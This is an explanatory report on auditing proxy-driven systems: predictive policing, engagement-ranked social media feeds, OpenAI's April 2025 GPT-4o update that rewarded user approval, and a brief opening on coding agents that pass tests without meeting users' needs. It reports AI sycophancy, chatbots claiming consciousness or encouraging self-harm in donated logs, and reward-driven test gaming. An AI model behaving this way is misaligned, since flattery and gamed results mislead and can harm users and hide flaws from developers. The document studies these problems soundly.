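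Without the survey, the arrests could have meant that those two areas had far more drug crime. The algorithm's predictions would have looked accurate, because the police would have kept recording crimes where it sent them. The survey gave Lum and Isaac an estimate of H that did not depend on patrols.

The estimate could be wrong because it applied national patterns of drug use to Oakland, and some people may have hidden their drug use from the survey. It also assumed that people commit drug crimes where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum defends that assumption by arguing that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. But dealing may well cluster in a few places. These problems could explain part of a 200-fold difference, but hardly all of it.

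#### What the simulation left open

In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crime in each place the algorithm targeted, and fed the larger numbers back into it. The algorithm predicted more and more crime in those places relative to the rest of the city. This result assumes that extra patrols find extra crime, but as Lum points out, it does not depend on the survey. Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure themselves, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work but not how strong one would be in a real city.

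PredPol also did not predict drug crimes. The company told Mic that it avoided them because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum had chosen drug crimes because an independent survey existed. Records of crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft, depend less on patrols. These records may still be biased if people in some neighbourhoods report less, but the Oakland results do not measure that bias.

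The Markup (2021) noted that Lum and Isaac's study did not use actual PredPol predictions, and that independent reviews were rare because companies had not released their raw data. Field experiments in Los Angeles used real predictions and found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between patrols that followed the algorithm and those that did not. This is evidence that the software did not make that mix worse, but arrest data alone are not enough to tell whether either set of patrols went where crime happened.

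### When outcome data repeat the error

If the police never arrest innocent people, the problem with arrest data comes down to one equation:

E[Y | R, G] = c(R, G) × E[H | R, G].

Here c is the chance that someone in group G with score R who reoffends is arrested for it. Suppose 30% of people with a certain score have a new arrest in both groups. Perhaps 40% of one group reoffended and police arrested three quarters of them, while 60% of the other group reoffended and police arrested half. The arrest records could look the same if both groups had reoffended at equal rates. Convictions and prison sentences do not help much, because they normally follow an arrest.

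An outcome audit can expose a flawed target only if its outcome measure does not share the flaw, or if the auditor knows in which direction the shared flaw biases the result. The hospital study met the second condition, because the flaws in its medical records probably made the gap in health look smaller than it was. With arrest records, the direction of the bias differs between drug crimes and assaults, and from city to city.

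Independent measures exist for some offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

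These measures work better for places than for people. A survey can estimate drug use in a neighbourhood that an algorithm has flagged, but it can't show whether a particular defendant with a COMPAS score of 8 committed another crime. To find that out, researchers would need to follow defendants after release and ask them in confidence about new offences. Such studies have mostly covered young people in a few places, and they rely on people admitting to crimes the police never discovered.

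## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Most large social media platforms rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely users are to click, reply, share or react in some other measurable way. Researchers can check this ranking by asking users whether they wanted to see a post. In 2023, researchers questioned Twitter users about individual tweets and found more anger and political hostility in the ranked feed than in an unranked one. Users also valued the ranked feed's political tweets less.

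It is harder to establish whether ranked feeds change people's political attitudes. Experiments run jointly with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found no detectable effect. Later experiments that did not involve the platforms found small effects.

### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter users write about 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company removes illegal posts, picks candidates for each user and then sorts them. Platforms make money from advertisements, so they try to keep users entertained. That goal is too vague to rank one post above another, so platforms use engagement as a proxy for it.

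A simple ranking formula starts with the probability, p, that the user will take each action. It multiplies each probability by a weight, w, that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w(click) × p(click) + w(reply) × p(reply) + w(share) × p(share).

Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5. The table shows the scores of two posts when a reply has a weight of 2 and when it has a weight of 10.

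| Post | p(click) | p(reply) | p(share) | Score, reply weight 2 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photos | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| An attack on a politician | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The wedding photos rank above the attack until the reply weight passes 3.75, when the order reverses. The predictions don't change with the weight, so checking their accuracy would not reveal which weight serves the user better. The formula also gives an angry reply the same value as a friendly one.

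### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site's main feed would favour interactions with friends and family over passive viewing. He said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve users' well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company called its new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

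Facebook also had a business motive, according to leaked internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. To measure its success, Facebook used a points system in which a like earned one point, a reaction emoji five and a significant comment 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

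Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and generally raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen. The company therefore had an early sign that the change was helping on its own measures while users' opinions of their feeds were getting worse.

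In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive articles were spreading furthest. One, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties described similar pressure. Facebook researchers wrote in an April 2019 report that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

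Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. They proposed removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted long chains of users would comment on or share. Facebook did this for political and health content in spring 2020, after early tests reduced the spread of false posts. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but, according to an employee's memo, said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was thus using MSI, the disputed objective, to decide whether to correct it.

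#### From the leaked documents to wider claims

Outsiders had noticed the pattern before the leak. In March 2019, Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* described a finding by NewsWhip, a social media tracking company, that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics. But outsiders could not see Facebook's user surveys or its staff's warnings until The Wall Street Journal published its articles in September 2021.

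The documents are good evidence of the points system, the survey results, the staff's concerns and Zuckerberg's reluctance to lose engagement. They are weaker evidence that the 2018 change made politics angrier, because the parties were describing their own behaviour and had a reason to blame Facebook for it. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the rise followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused much of it. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. This is a fair objection to blaming Facebook for those divisions, but it is consistent with the staff's narrower finding that the feed rewarded outrage.

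Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that from 2017 Facebook gave reaction emojis five times the value of a like. One employee warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline singled out anger even though all five new emojis, including "love", had the same weight. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. The documents therefore show that Facebook rewarded strong reactions of any kind and that its staff saw the risk, but not that it set out to reward anger.

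### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

Facebook's surveys were internal, but outside researchers ran a similar comparison on Twitter in February 2023, which they reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Twitter's algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

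The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension, a small program that can read and change web pages. The extension recorded the first ten tweets in the participant's ranked feed while covering the page so the participant could not read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers used Twitter's data service to collect the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements and private tweets.

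Participants then answered questions about all the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether the tweet had changed their view of people on the left or right. Finally, for each tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The survey took about half an hour. Some people repeated it with new tweets, bringing the total to 1,730 responses.

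| Participants' answers | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

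Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet participants valued tweets from the ranked feed only slightly more than the newest tweets, and valued its political tweets less. They also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the opposing political side after reading tweets from the ranked feed.

Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow angry accounts. Both feeds in the audit reflected the same choices about whom to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference between the feeds. The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, because people often follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed.

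The audit had limits. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past. Their politics could have biased their judgement of an author's tone, although the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar ratings from the text alone. The researchers recorded the order of tweets but not Twitter's scores, so they could not run the calibration test to see whether tweets with the same score were equally welcome.

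### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on participants' answers. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had rated, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, fewer partisan tweets and less political hostility.

But the improvement in political content came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's feed. The simulated feed made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. The feed was closer to what individual users wanted, but it could make their view of politics even more one-sided. Developers faced a related problem when they used user approval as a reward for chatbots.

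The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally welcome tweets by choosing the one without political hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. A real platform might do better because it could choose from far more.

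### Experiments with Meta during the 2020 election

The Twitter audit measured immediate reactions to tweets. To find out whether a feed changes people's attitudes over months, researchers need to assign people to different feeds at random. Meta allowed university researchers to do this during the 2020 American election.

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its 15 other academics. Meta could not restrict what they published, but it was closely involved in choosing the questions and designing the studies, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The project recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*.

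In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Their political attitudes did not detectably change. A chronological feed is therefore a useful comparison for an audit, but it is not necessarily a better feed.

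Another experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users, again for three months. Facebook's staff had blamed reshares for spreading angry content, so this was close to a direct test of their concern. Removing reshares cut how much political news people saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions. Guess concluded in a Princeton SPIA article (2023) that ranking and resharing strongly affect what people see, but that there was "limited evidence" of an effect on their politics.

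#### Emergency changes to the comparison feed

Meta changed Facebook's normal feed during the chronological experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper on the experiment did not report them.

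Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on news links and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. They argue that much of the reported advantage of Facebook's algorithm may have come from the emergency measures.

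A rough calculation suggests that the measures explain nearly half of the gap. It assumes that they cut the normal feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the normal feed would still have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, the drop began partway through the experiment, and false claims may have surged after the election.

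The original paper cautioned that results might differ with another ranking system, as its critics acknowledge. According to University College Dublin, Meta funded the study and employed 12 of the co-authors but had no right to approve the paper before publication. Neither point fully answers the criticism, because readers could not have known that the comparison feed changed during the study, and the exact dates and effects of most of the measures are still secret. The academics depended on Meta to keep the feed stable or disclose any changes.

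A 2026 study from the partnership, published in *Science Advances*, found that most users rarely saw posts from sources that repeatedly shared falsehoods, and that removing these posts did not measurably change users' beliefs. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher called the study the most rigorous evidence so far but warned that platforms might use it to clear themselves of blame.

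#### Turning an algorithm on or off

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests another reason for caution about the Meta results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users in summer 2023 to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X offered both feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. The final sample had 4,965 people.

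Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views, which matches the Meta result.

The accounts people follow may explain this. The ranked feed led users to follow more conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they had found there. Turning an algorithm off may therefore not undo its effects. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

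A shift in political views does not in itself prove that X's objective was wrong, since people disagree about whether the shift was good. But a measure of engagement would not reveal the shift. The Meta studies and the X experiment changed the feeds of a small number of people, while publishers and politicians kept writing for everyone else's ranked feed. If the main harm comes from the incentives that Peretti and the Polish party described, experiments of this kind would largely fail to detect it.

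### Re-ranking feeds without the platform's consent

A browser extension can both record a feed and change it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to reorder X's feed for 1,256 volunteers before the 2024 election. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

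When a participant opened X, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order about three seconds later. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, some participants saw flagged posts much lower in their feeds, while others saw extra flagged posts. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

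Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer flagged posts raised their ratings by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. Seeing fewer flagged posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, but a survey afterwards did not show this reduction. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

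In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. For up to six months around the same election, their extension showed 9,386 people either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives in their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. Some alternatives promoted posts that expressed curiosity or compassion, while others added reliable news or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

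On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points. The combined measure of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. One small change that is significant at the usual threshold, among ten main outcomes, is modest evidence, but the similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes the effect more believable.

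Both studies probably understate what a platform could achieve, because the extensions worked only in desktop browsers and most people use social media on their phones. Extensions also can't reach posts that the platform never sends to the user's browser, or reveal the platform's predictions and weights. But they let outsiders test a live feed with only the users' consent. This matters more now that X and Reddit have restricted access to data, although EU law gives some researchers a right to request it.

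### Does engagement reveal what people want?

A defender of engagement ranking can argue that people's behaviour (what economists call revealed preferences) is a better guide to what they want than their survey answers (stated preferences). Someone may tell a researcher that they want serious news and then scroll past it every day. Platforms also see billions of clicks but can survey only a few users about a few posts. People also spend more time with ranked feeds, which would be odd if they disliked them.

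This defence works better for some posts than for others. In the Twitter audit, people valued the ranked feed slightly more overall despite valuing its political tweets less, so the algorithm was probably better at choosing other kinds of tweets. Clicks may be a reasonable guide to which joke or football clip someone will enjoy.

People often respond to things they wish they had not seen, especially political posts. Someone who criticises a BuzzFeed article in a comment has shown that they wanted to criticise it, but not that they want to see more articles like it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users and likewise describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. They link the mismatch between X's feed and those values to conflicts within engagement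 itself.

A company also can't assume that its current ranking gets the most engagement. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. If time spent reveals what users prefer, X's users preferred the alternatives to the company's own ranking.

Yet across the three platforms, people with the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences than people with the normal ones. The decline was clearest for the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes. The most promising of the five feeds promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, which reduced polarisation without a significant decline in users' experience. A company that measured only time on the site, or only satisfaction, could not have identified this feed as the most promising.

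## ChatGPT updates rewarded by user approval

Chatbot developers can ask users whether they liked a reply, and these ratings seem a better guide to what people want than their clicks on social media posts. In April 2025 OpenAI used such ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered people so heavily that users complained immediately, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

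Users could see the flattery in ChatGPT's replies, but not the reward that had encouraged it or how the flattery affected other people. Later experiments found that flattering replies make people more certain that they are right and, over three weeks, slightly less satisfied with their social lives. The evidence that flattery causes severe harm, such as delusions, is much weaker.

### How ratings become a reward

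A chatbot starts as a model trained on large amounts of text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains it on examples of good replies written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model replies to practice prompts, and several reward signals score the replies. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

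In training, OpenAI rewards ChatGPT for replies that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's written principles, and that users like. People can't rate every reply produced in training, so developers commonly train a separate model to predict how people would rate them.

As in a feed's ranking formula, the weights matter. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal, and the total reward is

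R = quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on user approval. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With w at 0.25, the frank reply earns more, 0.875 against 0.725. With w at 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.1. The quality signal still prefers the frank reply, but it no longer decides the result.

### The April 2025 update

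The update combined several changes meant to improve ChatGPT's use of feedback and memory of past conversations, and to give it more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling users what pleases them). OpenAI did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

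Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The few users who tried the new version liked it. They were also more likely to come back each day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

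OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were therefore used both to train the model and to test it, much as complaints would be for the pothole model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would have done well on these tests.

People who talked to the model at length were less sure. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI relied on the positive user data despite these concerns. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

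The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

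The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, so the thumbs reward added in April can't fully explain ChatGPT's flattery. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### What users noticed

Users discovered the problem by reading their own conversations. One person mockingly asked about a soggy cereal café, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". People could see that this was bad advice without outcome data. OpenAI's staff then traced the flattery to the training reward, which no outsider could have done.

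OpenAI had an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other company leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigations team was searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but the company was not yet looking for signs of psychological distress. Its records could have shown how common conversations like those described in the emails were.

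Complaints are an uneven way to find this kind of error because many people like flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them. Some users worried that constant validation could lead people to cut off relationships. Others valued it as emotional support.

Flattery is also harder to recognise in personal advice. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether to stop speaking to her sister after an argument, and it takes her side. That may be good advice or a serious mistake, depending on facts she left out. A tester reading the reply cannot tell which, and the woman will probably give it a thumbs-up. If the advice was wrong, she may realise it only weeks later, when the sisters are still not speaking, and she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

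To find such errors, an evaluator has to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who received different replies.

### Signs of distress among users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for less than a week, so it cannot explain crises that began earlier or developed over the summer. The cases are a strong reason to investigate, but they cannot show how often ChatGPT contributed to a crisis or what would have happened without it.

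OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of distress. By then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the two models' replies in difficult conversations.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Reduction in undesired replies, GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
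|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is roughly 560,000 people. The estimates are uncertain because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. About a quarter of the time, the clinicians also disagreed on whether a reply was acceptable.

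More fundamentally, these numbers don't measure ChatGPT's effect on anyone. Some people with psychosis would use a popular chatbot even if it had no effect on their illness. OpenAI did not give comparable estimates for users of the April version, or compare users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT. The last column measures the quality of replies, and better replies may not improve outcomes.

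OpenAI could have studied the effect by following the users in its A/B test for longer, but the test would have had to be very large. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a normal week and a flattering model raises that to 0.105%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, OpenAI would need about 112,000 users on each version. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users that April, so it could have run a test of this size, but most outside researchers could not.

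A trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2024 shows the difference in scale. It followed 981 people for a month. At OpenAI's estimated rate, fewer than one case of psychosis or mania a week would be expected in a group that size. The trial could detect more common problems, such as loneliness. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the trial found no significant difference between the types of chatbot use that the researchers assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

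### Experiments with flattering replies

Researchers can run randomised experiments on effects milder than psychosis or mania. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of users' actions. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong. The GPT-4o version tested was from November 2024, which is further evidence that the problem did not begin with the April update.

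The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7.

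| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on belief in being right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warmer tone nor the label changed these effects significantly. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

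Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as better and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. A developer that rewards user approval or return visits would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper), so some of the difference may come from people giving way to criticism. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

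#### Three weeks of conversations

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, the researchers removed any affirming language from the replies in a second step.

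By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

These effects are small, and most of the other results were null. The flattering chatbot had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, their intellectual humility or their emotional well-being. The researchers had labelled the social satisfaction measure exploratory before the study began, so that result needs repeating. The trial also used topics where uncritical support could do damage, and many conversations in ordinary use would not involve such topics.

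Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,099 people that included the neutral condition missing from the earlier work by Cheng and colleagues. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who used the neutral one, and were just as able to see the other side. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself right, but the result makes it more likely that criticism produced part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

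### Chat logs donated by users

Researchers have studied past conversations because it would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot that might make them delusional. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. Where the researchers could identify the model, most chats were with GPT-4o.

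The team, which included a psychiatrist, listed 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. A language model checked every message for them. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers 77.9% of the time in a sample of 560 messages, so the figures are approximate.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as conscious. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

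Those last figures show a serious failure regardless of what happened next, because a chatbot should never encourage self-harm. The figures on flattery are harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of unharmed users. Unharmed users might receive almost as much flattery, in which case flattery would not explain why these 19 people came to harm. The order of events is also uncertain, since a user's growing delusion could prompt more extravagant replies as well as result from them. The researchers had no diagnoses and present their findings as correlations.

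Companies can draw a broader sample from their own records. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, using automated analysis to protect users' privacy. It estimated that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and that about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. This sample shows better than 19 donated logs can how common such conversations are. But the study still relies mainly on what people typed, and someone who stopped replying may have recovered or become much worse.

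### New release checks and newer models

After the April update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try updates early and announce even subtle changes. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide risk to its standard tests for new models.

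These checks should catch flattery as obvious as the café reply. They are less likely to catch bad advice that looks reasonable, because they mostly score replies and do not follow what users do afterwards.

OpenAI also said that it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but this may help less than it seems. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful for all three weeks and felt increasingly understood by it. A company that measured satisfaction over that period would still have rewarded flattery.

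Commercial pressure could also weaken the new checks. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily use 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. People return partly for that reason, but also for flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

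More recent models still flatter users, and how much they do so depends on how people access them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four models in their consumer apps and through their APIs, which programmers use to send prompts directly. The table shows rates of moral sycophancy, roughly how often a model takes the user's side in a moral conflict. The app figures are averages of three runs.

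| Model | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released newer models since, so this is not a ranking of current chatbots. ChatGPT-5.3 was slightly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the API, which is easier to test automatically, but more sycophantic in the apps. This is why outsiders need to test the product that people actually use.

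## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

Coding agents are AI models that edit code, run commands and propose changes to software projects. Developers train them partly by rewarding code that passes automated tests. Tests are quicker and less subjective than user ratings of a chatbot's replies, but code can pass its tests without doing what users need.

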